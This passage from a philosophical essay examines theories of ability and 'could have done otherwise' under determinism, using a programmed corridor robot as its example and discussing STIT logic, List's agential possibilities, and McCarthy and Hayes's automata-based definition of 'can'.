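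None of this determines which outcomes belong to an action. Once the pack has been shuffled, its order is fixed. If the top card is the queen of hearts, taking the top card leads to a red card in every world where the pack is in its actual order. You then have an action that guarantees red, so Kenny's example no longer works. It works only if some of the 52 outcomes require the pack to be in a different order. We include those outcomes because you don't know the order, or because we have described the action in a way that ignores it. Determinism allows either, but we have to decide which outcomes to include before we can apply Brown's definition.

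### What she would do if she tried

An older theory, the conditional analysis, does not use a list of actions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, someone is able to do A if and only if she would do A if she tried. Versions go back to Hume and G. E. Moore. The condition does not mention ability, so if the analysis is correct, it explains ability in other terms. It also suits compatibilists, because determinism gives us no reason to think the robot would stay where it was if it sent a left command to its motors.

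The analysis handles Susie well. If she tried to utter the sentence about the world, she would succeed. It isn't clearly true that she would hit the bullseye if she tried, and it isn't clearly true that she can hit it.

Keith Lehrer's 1968 counterexample concerns people who are unable to try. In Mandelkern and colleagues' version, somebody offers a bowl of red candy to Larry, who has a pathological phobia of it, and nothing could induce him to take a piece. He seems unable to take one. But if he tried, he would presumably no longer have the phobia and would succeed. The conditional is therefore true even though he lacks the ability. Similarly, a man in a coma would walk if he tried, because he would have to be awake to try.

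Mandelkern and colleagues are not completely convinced that Larry would succeed, but they grant it. An incompatibilist can raise the same objection about the robot. With readings of 1 and 3, its program will never send the left command, so it doesn't help that the motors would respond to one. Adding "and the agent is able to try" would meet the objection, but only by using the notion of ability that the analysis was meant to explain.

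The conditional analysis also rules out abilities that people have. If a skilled golfer tries an easy shot and misses, it is false that he would succeed if he tried, yet we may still think he was able to make the shot. David can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and breathe abnormally.

The analysis also gets "cannot but" wrong. Suppose a lift has only two buttons, for the ground floor and the basement, and they are wired the wrong way round. If John tried not to go to the ground floor, he would press the basement button and arrive at the ground floor. The analysis therefore implies that he cannot but go to the ground floor and, by the same reasoning, that he cannot but go to the basement. But he can reach either floor by pressing the button marked for the other.

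Some philosophers have replaced the conditional with a disposition, so that having an ability means being disposed to do something when one tries. Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that this approach has some of the same problems as the conditional, as well as new ones.

### Trying something else

Mandelkern and colleagues keep the conditional but combine it with a list of actions. On their account, someone can do A if and only if, for some available action B, she would do A if she tried to do B. B may be A itself or a different action. David can breathe normally because he would do so if he tried to work on a paper. The golfer was able to make the shot if he would have made it by aiming to the right of a certain tree. "She cannot but do A" now means that she would do A whichever available action she tried, so John's lift is no longer a problem.

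Larry's case is different because it depends on whether taking a candy is on his list. Mandelkern and colleagues say it usually isn't. As a rough guide, they count an action as available if the agent could reasonably conclude in favour of it, given the goal under discussion or the opposite goal. Larry could not reasonably conclude in favour of taking the candy because of his phobia.

Knowledge also affects the list. In an example from Timothy Williamson, Lizzie faces a hundred buttons, exactly one of which wins a prize, and she has one press. She can press button 7, which is the winning one, and this suggests that she can win. But if the buttons were in the cockpit of a falling plane and one turned on the autopilot, the crew would be right to blame her for saying "I can turn it on" when she didn't know which to press. Mandelkern and colleagues distinguish two readings of "can". On the subjective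 reading, an action is available only if Lizzie knows, from the information she has, that it would achieve the goal. On the objective reading, the relevant information includes all the facts about her situation, so a bystander may truly say, "She can win; she just has to push the seventh button".

We could change the robot in the same way by covering its sensors. It can still go to either room. On the objective reading it can get 3 units, since the right command would get them, but on the subjective reading it can't, because nothing in its memory indicates which command is right.

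Their account handles Kenny's card example less well. It uses Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, on which there is a single closest world where you try to draw a card. In that world the card is red or it is black, so either you can draw a red card or you can draw a black one, contrary to what Kenny claimed. Mandelkern and colleagues accept this, but say there may be no fact about which is true.

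### Does success show ability?

David Boylan, one of the three, later rejected that reply. In *Does Success Entail Ability?*, he points out that if you actually try to draw a card, the closest world where you try is the actual world. If you then draw a red card, it is settled that "you can draw a red card" was true, so there is no indeterminacy to appeal to. The joint theory therefore makes success sufficient for ability whenever the agent tries some available action.

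There are good reasons to want that result. J. L. Austin thought that if a golfer sinks a putt, it follows that he was able to sink it. Once a poor darts player has hit the bullseye, we have to admit that he was able to hit it on that throw. It also sounds absurd to say, "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will". If "can't" entails "won't", then "will" seems to entail "can".

Boylan gives a counterexample to the principle that success entails ability. A darts player never misses the board, but he often hits the bottom half when he aims for the top, and the top when he aims for the bottom. He will hit one half or the other, so the principle implies that either he can hit the top or he can hit the bottom. Before the throw, neither claim seems true. Now suppose we divide the board into a million numbered regions. He is certain to hit one of them, so the principle implies that there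 is some tiny region he can hit, which is hard to believe.

To account for this, Boylan allows claims about ability to be neither true nor false. "She can do A" is true if some available action settles that she does A, false if every available action settles that she doesn't, and otherwise indeterminate. Before the throw, it is indeterminate whether the poor player can hit the top half. If he is going to hit it, "he will" may be true while "he can" is indeterminate, so success doesn't entail ability. But "he can't" is true only if every available action rules out a hit, so "can't" still entails "won't". Once he has hit it, it is settled that what he tried led to the hit, so "he was able to hit it" is true. According to Boylan, Willer's theory also separates success from ability and keeps the step from "can't" to "won't", but it doesn't explain why past success seems to prove past ability.

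I think Boylan has the better account of what people say. But a program choosing its next action has more use for the claim made before the throw, and Boylan, Brown and Willer agree that the agent can't be relied on at that point to produce a lucky outcome. The dispute is also only about actions that agents perform. If success entails ability, it follows that the robot can go right, but nothing follows about the left turn it doesn't make.

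### Where the list comes from

Suppose the robot's available actions are sending the left command and sending the right command. If the left door is open, the left command takes it into the left room in every outcome we are considering, so Brown, Willer, Boylan and the joint theory all imply that it can go left. If the door is locked, all four imply that it can't go left. Both are the results we wanted from the ability reading.

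If we remove the left command from the list but leave the door open, all four theories imply that the robot is not able to go left and cannot but go right. If we list only actions that the laws and the past allow, the list has one entry, and "can" collapses as it did in the functional frame. The logical principles are compatible with either list.

Most of these philosophers say that they don't derive the list from anything more basic. Willer says that an action is available if the agent has enough understanding of how to achieve the outcome, but declines to say what that understanding consists in. Mandelkern and colleagues admit that facts about ability may influence which actions count as available, but say they want to clarify ability, not reduce it. Boylan, who treats available actions as the agent's options, gives much the same reply to the worry that an option is already something the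 agent is able to do.

That is a fair defence of a theory of meaning. A theory of "if" can specify which inferences are valid without specifying which conditionals are true, and these theories do the same for "can". They also constrain any later account of options. For example, a rule that listed "draw a red card" as an option for someone holding a shuffled pack would be bad for an agent that has to rely on its plans.

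A defender can also say that none of this requires an indeterministic world. Boylan deliberately leaves open whether the microscopic facts and the laws settle how a coin will land. He needs only that the coin could land either way in the everyday sense, in which we hold fixed only some relevant facts, such as its having two sides. Similarly, we can leave the robot's readings and program out of the facts we hold fixed, as Lewis would. Santorio (2025), in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, gives an account that suits machines further, because it uses no notion of agency. He returns to Kratzer's ◇ and adds a presupposition, roughly that a state of the subject is causally sufficient for the action.

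Boylan's treatment of Larry raises a problem because it holds more facts fixed. Larry's circumstances, including his phobia, determine that he won't take a candy, so none of his available actions involves taking one. But the robot's circumstances, including its program and readings, also determine that it won't go left. If Larry can't take a candy because of his phobia, an incompatibilist will ask why the robot can go left despite its program.

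A plausible answer is that nothing could induce Larry to take the candy, whereas 4 units in the left room would have induced the robot to go left. Larry's phobia prevents him from responding to reasons, while the robot responds to them through its program. This convinces me that the left command belongs on the robot's list and the candy doesn't belong on Larry's. But the answer relies on what the robot would have done with different readings, and an incompatibilist can accept all of that, as Steward pointed out against Dennett.

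## Logics of choice built on a branching future

Theories of "can" that use a list of available actions leave open where the list comes from. In STIT logic, named after the phrase "seeing to it that", an agent can have several actions available only if the future can still go several ways. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced the approach in 1988. It relies on Arthur Prior's indeterministic tense logic, as Horty (1996) notes in *Agency and obligation*, so it is hard to apply to a deterministic agent.

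### From a tree to a choice

Canavotto (2020), in *Where Responsibility Takes You*, sets out the standard models. They start with moments ordered in time. A moment may have several possible continuations but only one past, so the moments form a tree. A history is a complete path through the tree. The histories that pass through a moment are the courses of events still open at that moment.

A sentence about the future may be true on one of these histories and false on another, so logicians evaluate sentences at a moment and a history together, written m/h. Here □p means that p is true at m on every history through m, that is, p is settled. ◇p means that p is true at m on at least one such history.

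The models then add agents. At each moment, an agent's possible choices divide the histories through that moment into cells, with each history in exactly one cell. Acting means choosing a cell, which rules out the histories outside it. In an example from Belnap, Perloff and Xu's *Facing the Future* (2001), Jones butters the toast and so rules out every history in which he doesn't, but much else about the future stays open.

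Choices have to meet two conditions. First, an agent can't choose between histories that have not yet divided, so the robot can't select now between two histories that separate only tomorrow. Second, any combination of choices, one for each agent, must have at least one history in common. This second condition, called independence, is a strong assumption. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018), in *Action theories*, imagine two agents in front of a door too narrow for both. Each can go through if the other does nothing, but they can't both go through at once. They can both *try* to, so independence fits attempts better than successful actions.

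Independence also prevents one agent from making another do something at the same moment. Suppose a technician sees to it that the robot sees to it that p. The technician's cell shares a history with each of the robot's cells, so p must hold throughout all of the robot's cells. Therefore p holds on every history and was already settled.

### Three operators and four histories

With one agent in view, the definitions are:

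- **Chellas's operator.** [cstit]p is true at m/h if and only if p is true at m on every history in the cell that contains h.
- **The deliberative operator.** [dstit]p is true at m/h if and only if [cstit]p is true there and p is false at m on some other history through m.
- **Ability.** ◇[cstit]p is true if and only if p is true throughout at least one of the agent's cells.

The first operator is named after the logician Brian Chellas. Franz von Kutschera proposed the second in 1986, and John Horty arrived at it independently. Horty and Belnap (1995) compare it with other operators of this kind in *The deliberative stit*. According to Canavotto, the name "deliberative" goes back to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate only about what is future and could be otherwise.

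Suppose for now that the corridor robot's world is indeterministic and that both of its commands are open at moment m. Chance will determine whether the mains power stays on. The left charger has a backup battery and the right one doesn't.

| History | Robot's choice | Mains power | Charge gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | Left | Stays on | 1 |
| h2 | Left | Fails | 1 |
| h3 | Right | Stays on | 3 |
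| h4 | Right | Fails | 0 |

The robot has two cells, {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}. Let h3 be the history that actually unfolds.

| Sentence p | True on | [cstit]p at m/h3 | [dstit]p at m/h3 | ◇[cstit]p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It goes right | h3, h4 | True | True | True |
| It goes left | h1, h2 | False | False | True |
| It gains some charge | h1, h2, h3 | False | False | True |
| It gains 3 units | h3 | False | False | False |
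| The mains power stays on | h1, h3 | False | False | False |
| It goes left or right | All four | True | False | True |

On h3 the robot gains 3 units without having seen to it, because the power might have failed. It also lacked the ability to gain 3 units, although it was able to ensure some charge by going left. The first two operators differ in the last row because Chellas's operator applies to anything settled, including truths of arithmetic, while the deliberative operator excludes anything settled.

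Ability here has the same form as Brown's, so Herzig and colleagues are wrong to class it as a normal diamond operator. Each of the robot's cells guarantees that the power stays on or fails, but neither cell guarantees either outcome.

### Could have done otherwise

Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, complains that without an operator for agency, anyone who tries to say what "otherwise" means "runs out of places to put a negation". With one, we can distinguish three claims about an agent that saw to it that p:

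- ◇¬p: things might have gone otherwise.
- ◇[cstit]¬p: the agent could have made sure that p was false.
- ◇[dstit]¬[dstit]p: the agent could have refrained from seeing to it that p.

If p is "the robot goes right", all three claims are true at m/h3. If the robot goes left and p is "it gains some charge", only the first and third are true. On h1 the robot has seen to it that it gains some charge. It could not have made sure of gaining none, since going right might have brought it 3 units. But it could have refrained from making sure of gaining some by going right, because whether it gained any would then have depended on the mains.

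The third claim follows whenever [dstit]p is true. If p is false on some history, the agent does not guarantee p on any history in the same cell. By choosing that cell, the agent would have made sure that it did not see to it that p. That result was not settled in advance, because the agent actually did see to it that p.

Belnap reached a different conclusion for an older operator, which applies when an earlier choice guaranteed the present result. In his example, the agent's alternative leaves it to chance whether a second choice about p will ever come up. If the second choice never comes up, the agent has neither seen to it that p nor refrained from doing so. So no single choice would have guaranteed refraining. Belnap adds that this agent did have a strategy for not seeing to it that p, but he thinks this is very different from what most writers on free will meant by "could have done otherwise".

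### What happens with one history

If histories are the courses of events that the laws allow, determinism leaves exactly one history through each moment . Let h be the only history through m. There is only one way to divide a set with one member, so the agent has a single cell, {h}. Three results follow for every sentence p:

1. [cstit]p is true at m/h if and only if p is true on every history in {h}, that is, if and only if p is true at m/h. Chellas's operator adds nothing to p.
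2. [dstit]p is false at m/h. It would require p to be true on h and false on some history through m, and h is the only one.
3. ◇[cstit]p is true if and only if p is true. The agent is able to bring about exactly what happens.

The robot therefore sees to everything that is true under Chellas's operator, including facts about the weather, while no agent ever sees to anything under the deliberative operator. All three versions of "could have done otherwise" are false whenever p is true.

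Indeterminism elsewhere in the world would not give the robot more than one option. Suppose the mains power is still a matter of chance, but the robot's program and readings settle that it goes right. Only h3 and h4 now pass through m, and they lie in the same cell. [cstit]p then amounts to □p, and [dstit]p would require p to be both settled and not settled, so it is again false for every p. Belnap calls such a choice vacuous, and suggests that most of us may be in this position most of the time, and certainly when we are asleep.

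These results agree with incompatibilism, but they don't independently show that determinism removes options, because they depend on a definition that lets an agent choose only among histories passing through its actual moment. Van Inwagen's argument about might-worlds relies on a similar assumption, and a compatibilist can reject both.

### What agents can force

Two logics from computer science describe agents' abilities without describing what they actually do. Marc Pauly's coalition logic, published in 2001 and 2002, uses models in which each agent has a set of actions at each state. An outcome function maps each combination of actions, one per agent, to a single next state. The formula [I]p is true if the group I has a joint action that makes p true in the next state, whatever the other agents do.

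If we treat the mains supply as a second player with two "actions", staying on and failing, the four histories become four outcomes. The robot can force an outcome in which it gains some charge, but it can force a gain of 3 units only together with the supply. *Logics of agency* (2018), a set of lecture slides from the EASSS summer school, treats the prisoner's dilemma in the same way within STIT logic. Each prisoner's choice leaves two histories open, and the two choices together leave one.

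Coalition logic covers only the next step. Alternating-time temporal logic, developed by Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman, covers longer stretches. Its formula ⟨⟨I⟩⟩p means that the group I has a strategy, a plan for choosing actions as events unfold, that guarantees p. Suppose the robot may try the right charger once a day for as long as it likes. If the supply can fail every time, no strategy guarantees that the robot will ever gain 3 units.

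Herzig and colleagues point out that both logics lack a notion of actual agency and that their formulas don't name actions. Both logics can express that the robot is able to force its own arrival in the left room, but not that it saw to its arrival in the right one. STIT logic can express both. Jan Broersen, Andreas Herzig and Nicolas Troquard proved in 2006 that coalition logic can be translated into STIT logic. The formula [I]p becomes ◇[I cstit]Xp, where X means "at the next moment". The translation assumes that time moves in steps without end and that all the agents' choices together determine the next moment.

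Coalition logic doesn't specify which action an agent takes, so its models can give a deterministic robot two actions without contradiction. But the modeller has to include both actions. If we give every agent only the action its program will select, the collapse returns and each agent can do only what it will do.

### What the tree stands for

Belnap intended the tree as a description of the world. In the 1991 paper he adopts the view that branching time is "objective metaphysics", and *Branching histories approach to indeterminism and free will* (Belnap 2002) places objective possibilities "in Our World". His later theory of branching space-times, presented in *Newtonian determinism to branching space-times indeterminism in two moves*, allows indeterminism to be local, so the future can be open in one place without being open everywhere. *Indeterminism is a modal notion* (Placek and Belnap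 2012) defends that theory against criticisms by the philosopher of physics John Earman.

On this reading, what an agent could have done doesn't depend on what anyone knows or how anyone describes the situation. That is an advantage if we want "could" to express a fact about the agent's position. One drawback is that Kenny's card example no longer works, since the order of the pack is already settled.

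The larger problem is that a deterministic robot has no options, and an indeterministic robot might not have them either. Suppose a stray particle may or may not flip a digit in the robot's memory, and the robot goes left if it does. There are then two histories through the moment, one for each room. We could put them in separate cells and say that the robot chooses between them, or put them in one cell and say that chance decides. Both models satisfy the two conditions on choice. Belnap openly adds agents and their choices to the tree as a further postulate, remarking that one can't get something for nothing. He also sets aside the logics that computer scientists use for programs, because they concern action only in a wide sense that includes the action of starter motors. He might not have counted the robot as an agent.

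A tree can instead serve as a model for specifying or planning what a system does. *Reasoning about Choice*, by van der Hoek, Troquard and Wooldridge, begins with states joined by arrows, each standing for an action with a definite result. An agent makes a choice by deleting arrows, but every state must keep at least one. "The agent can choose so that p" is true if p holds after some permitted deletion.

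In a graph of the corridor, one arrow leads from the corridor to the left room and another to the right room, and each room has an arrow back to itself. The robot can delete the right arrow, delete the left arrow or keep both. So one choice guarantees that it will be in the left room next, and another guarantees the right room. Its program corresponds to deleting the left arrow, which leaves a functional frame in which the robot has no further choice to make.

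Van der Hoek and colleagues give an example in which the same thing happens to a person. A man goes to work every day and can afterwards either go home or retire. In the full graph, he keeps reaching a point from which he can retire. If he chooses never to retire, his choice deletes the arrow to retirement, and he cannot retire from any point in the remaining graph, even though his employer's rules and his pension have not changed. Whether "he can retire" is true depends on whether we evaluate it before or after we build his decision into the model.

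Van der Hoek and colleagues justify deleting arrows down to a single path by saying that agents are the source of indeterminism, which sounds like Belnap's view, but their mathematics doesn't require that assumption. Two arrows out of the corridor can represent how the doors and motors would respond to each command, with the robot's program left out, and a deterministic computer can check whether a formula is true of such a graph. An incompatibilist can correctly object that the graph contains a path that the past and the laws exclude, so it can't show that the robot had the power to go left in van Inwagen's sense. But a designer comparing two programs needs both arrows, since a graph with one program built in could not represent the other.

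But the designer's arrows have to be correct, and an arrow into the left room is correct only if the counterfactual about the left command is true.

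## Possibility described at the level of the agent

A tree of histories needs a set of states and rules for which can follow which, but the states don't have to be those of physics. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2011), the philosopher Christian List uses the coarser states that psychology and economics use to describe people. He argues that a tree of these states can branch even if physical histories never do, so an agent in a deterministic world can have more than one possible action.

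List concedes more to incompatibilists than many compatibilists do. He agrees that free will requires the ability to do otherwise, and he takes "she can do otherwise" to mean that her doing otherwise is possible, in the sense of ◇. He refuses to explain this ability by what the agent would do if she tried, for much the same reason as Lehrer. A general disposition to succeed doesn't explain it either, because a pianist may be disposed to play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly and yet freeze at an audition, where she can do little to play better.

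Determinism implies that only one future is physically possible. To conclude that the agent has only one possible action, we also need the premise that whatever limits physical possibility in this way limits what is possible for the agent. List denies that premise. Menges (2021) says in *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description* that many authors have recently placed determinism and free will on different levels like this.

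### A branch made from four physical states

List represents a physical history as a function that gives the state of the world at each moment. The laws fix which histories are possible, and under determinism possible histories never branch.

He then adds a map from physical states to agential states. An agential state is the condition of an agent and its large-scale surroundings, as our best theory of human behaviour would describe it. Each physical state maps to one agential state, but many physical states can map to the same one, just as many arrangements of molecules can make up a cup of coffee at 60 degrees. Applying the map at every moment turns each physical history into an agential history.

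An action is possible for the agent at a given moment if the agent performs it in some agential history that matches the actual one up to that moment.

A small example has four physical states. State 1 always leads to 3, and state 2 always leads to 4. States 1 and 2 both count as agential state A, while 3 counts as B and 4 counts as C.

| Physical history | Agential history |
|---|---|
| 1, then 3 | A, then B |
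| 2, then 4 | A, then C |

A has two successors, B and C, although no physical state has more than one. In A, it is possible that either B or C comes next. Neither is necessary, but it is necessary that one of them comes next. An agent with a real choice seemed to be in exactly this position, which is impossible in a functional frame.

Coarse states don't always produce branches. If state 4 also counted as B, then only B could follow A, even though A would still cover two physical states. Branching also requires a shared agential past. Suppose the moment before A counts as D in the history that runs through state 1, and as E in the one that runs through state 2. The agential histories are then D-A-B and E-A-C, which differ before A, so neither is accessible from the other. An agent therefore can't regain an alternative just because its present description omits a detail that an earlier one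 contained.

### What the coarse relation lets in

Holding the whole physical past fixed left only one history, but holding only the laws fixed allowed far too many, including those in which van Inwagen had set out for Jerusalem early enough. List's relation holds the laws and the agential past fixed. It excludes those histories because van Inwagen is a long way from Jerusalem in his agential past.

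Whether the corridor robot can go left depends on what its agential state includes. If the state omits the two readings, some histories with the same agential past have more charge on the left, and the robot goes left in those histories. If the state includes the readings and the robot's preference for more charge, a robot in working order goes right. But the state may still omit a stray particle that is about to flip a digit in the robot's memory. One history with such a particle makes the left turn possible by List's definition, although that turn would be a malfunction.

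The definition is also too weak to capture ability. The order of a shuffled pack of cards is not part of the agential state of someone who has not looked at it. Drawing a red card and drawing a black card are therefore both possible for her, but, as Kenny pointed out, she can't do either on request. List does not claim that possibility is enough for free will, and his later work also requires control over the action, which the card player lacks.

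### Why List thinks the branch is real

List (2023), in *Agential possibilities*, bases his case on how we explain what people do. We use beliefs and goals to explain why a taxi driver takes you to the address you gave or why people turn up for appointments. Nobody would know how to begin explaining these things from particles alone. Explanations by beliefs and goals are usually contrastive, in that they explain why someone turned up *rather than* stayed at home, and List thinks they presuppose that the person could have done either.

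List adds that each level of explanation has its own notion of possibility, just as it has its own concepts, such as metabolism, which biologists talk about and particle physicists don't. He thinks it makes sense to ask whether the world is deterministic only if we specify a level, and that the same system can be deterministic at a lower level and indeterministic at a higher one. He cites the philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield, who argues that the dynamics at different levels need not agree.

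This allows List to accept much of Helen Steward's 2012 book on agency. She holds that agents settle matters that were open until they acted, and concludes that there could be no agents in a deterministic world. List agrees that he settled something when he chose coffee over tea, but he thinks the matter had to be open only at the level of agency.

His argument from contrastive explanation is weaker than it looks. We can explain why a bridge collapsed rather than stood by saying that the load was too heavy, without supposing that it could have stood under the same load. Similarly, we can explain why the robot went right rather than left by saying that the right room held more charge. The explanation identifies what would have made the difference, but it doesn't require both turns to have been possible with readings of 1 and 3.

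### Fixing the physical state

The main objection to List is that the world's actual state leaves only one option possible. Suppose the world is in state 1. Only state 3 can follow, and state 3 counts as B, so only B can follow. C could follow only from state 2, and the world is not in state 2.

Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, develops this objection with a probabilistic model. Part of it has the same structure as the four-state example. Two physical states, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5, count as the same agential state but lead to different agential states. A third, with probability 0.2, counts as something else. Given the shared agential state, the two outcomes have probabilities of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so the future seems to branch.

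But the world is in exactly one physical state, and when Gebharter gives that state a probability of 1, only one agential history has a probability above zero. He concludes that the intermediate probabilities could only represent someone's ignorance of the physical state, so they might explain why a deterministic agent feels free but wouldn't make it free.

The charge of ignorance is not quite right, because the branch depends on the law and the map, whatever anyone knows. Someone who discovered that the world was in state 1 would know that B was coming, but A would still cover states 1 and 2, and state 2 would still lead to C. Determinism alone also doesn't require us to hold the actual physical state fixed when we ask what an agent can do, since an indeterministic world is also in exactly one physical state at a time. Gebharter needs the further claim that what is possible for the agent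 must be compatible with the actual physical state, which is very close to the linking premise that List denies.

There are good reasons to think that an agent-level description can leave out facts that affect what the agent can do. Suppose that a crack in a robot's circuit, too small to appear in any theory of agents, will stop the left command from reaching the motors. Other physical states with the same agential description have no crack, and in some of them the robot goes left. Going left is therefore possible by List's definition, but a technician who found the crack would rightly say that the robot can't go left. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses an "atomic slit case" to make the related point that physical information bears on what is possible for an agent.

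List could add the crack to the agential description because it affects what the robot does. But the difference between states 1 and 2 also affects what the agent does, and adding it too would remove the branch. A defender might answer that the crack obstructs a decision, whereas the difference between 1 and 2 is part of how the agent reaches one. That distinction seems sensible, but it relies on a view about obstacles and control that the map doesn't provide.

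List's own argument against the conditional analysis creates a problem for him. In it he quotes Susan Hurley's claim that the ability to do otherwise requires a possibility of acting otherwise "holding all else constant". In the four-state example, C follows A only if the physical state is different, so List has to take "all else" to mean everything else in the agential description. Gebharter takes the phrase to cover the actual past and the laws, and incompatibilists will agree with him.

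The usual compatibilist replies to the consequence argument deny either that the past is fixed or that the laws are fixed. *No Easy Compatibilism* notes that many philosophers are unwilling to accept such denials, and includes List among those who claim to have a new way of showing that determinism is no threat. But if the world is in state 1, a history that leads to C differs from the actual one in its physical past all the way back, even if its agential past is the same. No one has a choice about the physical past, and no one seems to have a choice about which agential state a given physical state fixes. The consequence argument can therefore start from physics and use List's own map from physical to agential states to reach a conclusion about the agent's action. To resist it, List has to reject one of its premises or rules, as other compatibilists do.

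### Worlds slightly different from the actual one

Dennett's treatment of Austin's missed putt also appears in *Who's Afraid of Determinism?*, a 2002 article by Christopher Taylor and Dennett. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (2010) summarises the article. Taylor and Dennett call considering slightly different worlds the "broad method", and considering only worlds exactly like ours the "narrow method".

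List finds the broad method somewhat ad hoc and presents his own as more systematic. He has a point. If we keep moving to a world slightly different from the last, we eventually reach one nothing like ours, so anyone using the broad method has to say how much difference is too much. List's method doesn't need such a limit, because two agential histories either match up to a given moment or they don't. But List still has to decide which details belong in an agential state, and the verdict on the robot depends on that decision.

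| What must match the actual history | Can the robot go left? |
|---|---|
| The laws and the whole physical past | No |
| The laws and an agential past that includes the readings | Only through a malfunction |
| The laws and an agential past that never includes the readings | Yes |
| Nearly everything, as Taylor and Dennett propose | Yes, if a left reading of 4 is a small enough change |

Incompatibilists can accept the last row, as Steward pointed out. She mainly criticizes an argument in Dennett's 2003 book *Freedom Evolves* that determinism doesn't make everything inevitable. Dennett uses John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. A fixed rule determines the next pattern from the present one. Some patterns tend to survive collisions. An "eater", for example, can destroy a moving pattern called a "glider" and then repair itself. Dennett regards such patterns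 as avoiding harm. He reasons that any harm they avoid was avoidable, so not everything in this deterministic world is inevitable.

Steward replies that the avoided harms never happened, while incompatibilists claim only that whatever *does* happen is inevitable. Dennett therefore needs to add that the harms could have happened, which is true on the broad method. But "inevitable" means roughly that nothing else could have happened, so its meaning also varies with the method. On the narrow method, everything that happens on the grid is still inevitable. Dennett excludes this sense by appealing to the word's original meaning, "unavoidable", but Steward doesn't see why etymology should settle the matter.

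She also denies that we can learn what Austin could have done from what he does in other worlds. Suppose a duck quacked as he putted. If he holes the putt in the closest worlds without the quack, he *would* have holed it. If he holes it in only some of them, he *might* have, but that could be true of someone with no skill at golf. And if we ask whether he *could* have holed it in those worlds, we are asking the original question again. Steward thinks that "he could have holed it" attributes an ability to Austin as he actually was, a good golfer with a short putt and light winds, and that adding "given conditions exactly as they were" doesn't make the claim false. She concludes that such everyday claims conflict with determinism, and regards this as a reason to doubt determinism.

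Her distinction between "might" and "could" also counts against List, because his ◇ requires only that the agent does the thing in some history. Her own view helps less with the robot, because we have stipulated that its world is deterministic and so can't defend the claim that it could have gone left by doubting determinism.

### Which machines have alternatives

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies his account to machines. He gives three conditions for free will: the system acts on goals and representations of the world, it has alternative possibilities, and it has causal control over its actions. He proposes that a system meets these conditions if we have good explanatory reasons to view it as meeting them. A system that runs deterministic algorithms can still qualify, because a description in terms of goals and representations may leave several actions possible even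 though each state fixes the next at the level of logic gates. A predictable system can qualify too, just as List still chooses a non-alcoholic drink when his friends can predict that he will order one.

He thinks it is a real possibility that some AI systems have free will in this sense. Language models might only produce statistically suitable text, without stable beliefs. But he cites research suggesting that internal states that function as beliefs could help a model predict text, and he regards the question as largely empirical. Free will as he defines it does not imply consciousness, and it is not enough for moral responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral thought.

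Simple machines fail the test. List says we can explain a chess computer equally well as an agent that considers every legal move and chooses the one with the best score, or as a device that takes each board position to a unique next position. He says we can also explain a thermostat equally well without treating it as an agent. In the paper's first version, List required that viewing a system as an agent be indispensable for explaining it. The 2025 revision requires good explanatory reasons for viewing it that way, and an agential explanation that is better than the alternative. A system could qualify if it were so complex that other explanations were not feasible in practice.

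On List's account, our verdict on whether a system has alternatives depends partly on the tools we have. Better methods for analysing how a network works internally could give us a workable low-level explanation, and so a reason to stop attributing alternatives to the system, even though it had not changed. List can reply that a good explanation of the system as an agent is only evidence of agency. But then the lack of a workable low-level explanation is weak evidence that the alternatives are real.

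The condition of causal control raises a different problem. An intention controls an action, in List's sense, if the agent would not have acted without it and would have acted with it in similar circumstances. This excludes the card player, because intending to draw a red card makes no difference to the colour she draws. But if an intention reliably leads to the action, the branch has to come before the agent forms the intention. If physical details outside the agential description settle which intention the agent forms, the choice looks like luck. List makes this objection to views that rely on random events in the brain. If the agent's beliefs and goals settle the intention instead, a full description of them leaves no branch.

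The corridor robot is even simpler than the chess computer. We can explain everything it does by saying that it drives to the room with the higher reading, so List's test gives us no reason to credit it with alternatives. But he allows in a footnote that we may not have eliminated choice from the chess computer if we still need its scoring function to state which position comes next. The program applies that function to every legal move and plays only one.

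## Defining "can" by cutting the agent's output lines

To score its legal moves, a chess program must compute where each one would lead, but it doesn't need to predict which one it will play. In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes based a definition of "can" on separating a move's result from the program's choice in this way, and McCarthy (2000) revised it. They treat the world as a system of finite automata joined by lines that carry signals. The signals an automaton sends depend only on its present state, and the starting states of all the automata determine the system's entire history.

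To find out what an automaton p can do, we disconnect every line that leaves p and feed signals into those lines from outside. Everything else in the system obeys the same equations as before. p can bring about a condition if and only if some sequence of outside signals eventually puts the system into a state that meets it. We ignore the rule that determines which signals p actually sends.

In the corridor, let p be the robot's program and let its one output line carry commands to the motors. We cut that line and feed in "left", while the readings stay at 1 and 3. If the left door is open, the robot enters the left room, so p can bring that about. If the door is locked, no command gets the robot through, because cutting the line doesn't change the lock's equations.

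Because only p's own signals may depart from the equations, the cut distinguishes the open door from the locked one, which Lewis's small miracles did not do. The cracked circuit that caused trouble for List also lies beyond the cut, so a robot with that crack can't go left.

### Three automata

McCarthy and Hayes illustrate the definition with a system of three automata whose states are whole numbers. Automaton 1 sends signal s1 to automaton 2, automaton 2 sends s2 to automaton 1, and automaton 3 sends s3 to automaton 2.

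| Automaton | Next state | Signal it sends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 + s2 | s1 = 2 if a1 = 0, otherwise 1 |
| 2 | a2 + s1 + 2 × s3 | s2 = 1 |
| 3 | 0 if a3 = 0, otherwise a3 + 1 | s3 = 0 if a3 = 0, otherwise 1 |

All three start in state 0, so automaton 1 sends 2 and automaton 3 sends 0. This puts automaton 2 in state 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 at time 1. By then automaton 1 has moved to state 1, and it sends 1 from then on, so automaton 2 moves through states 3, 4, 5 and so on and is never in state 1.

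If we now cut the line from automaton 1 and feed in a 1 at time 0, automaton 2 goes to state 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. So automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1, but it won't.

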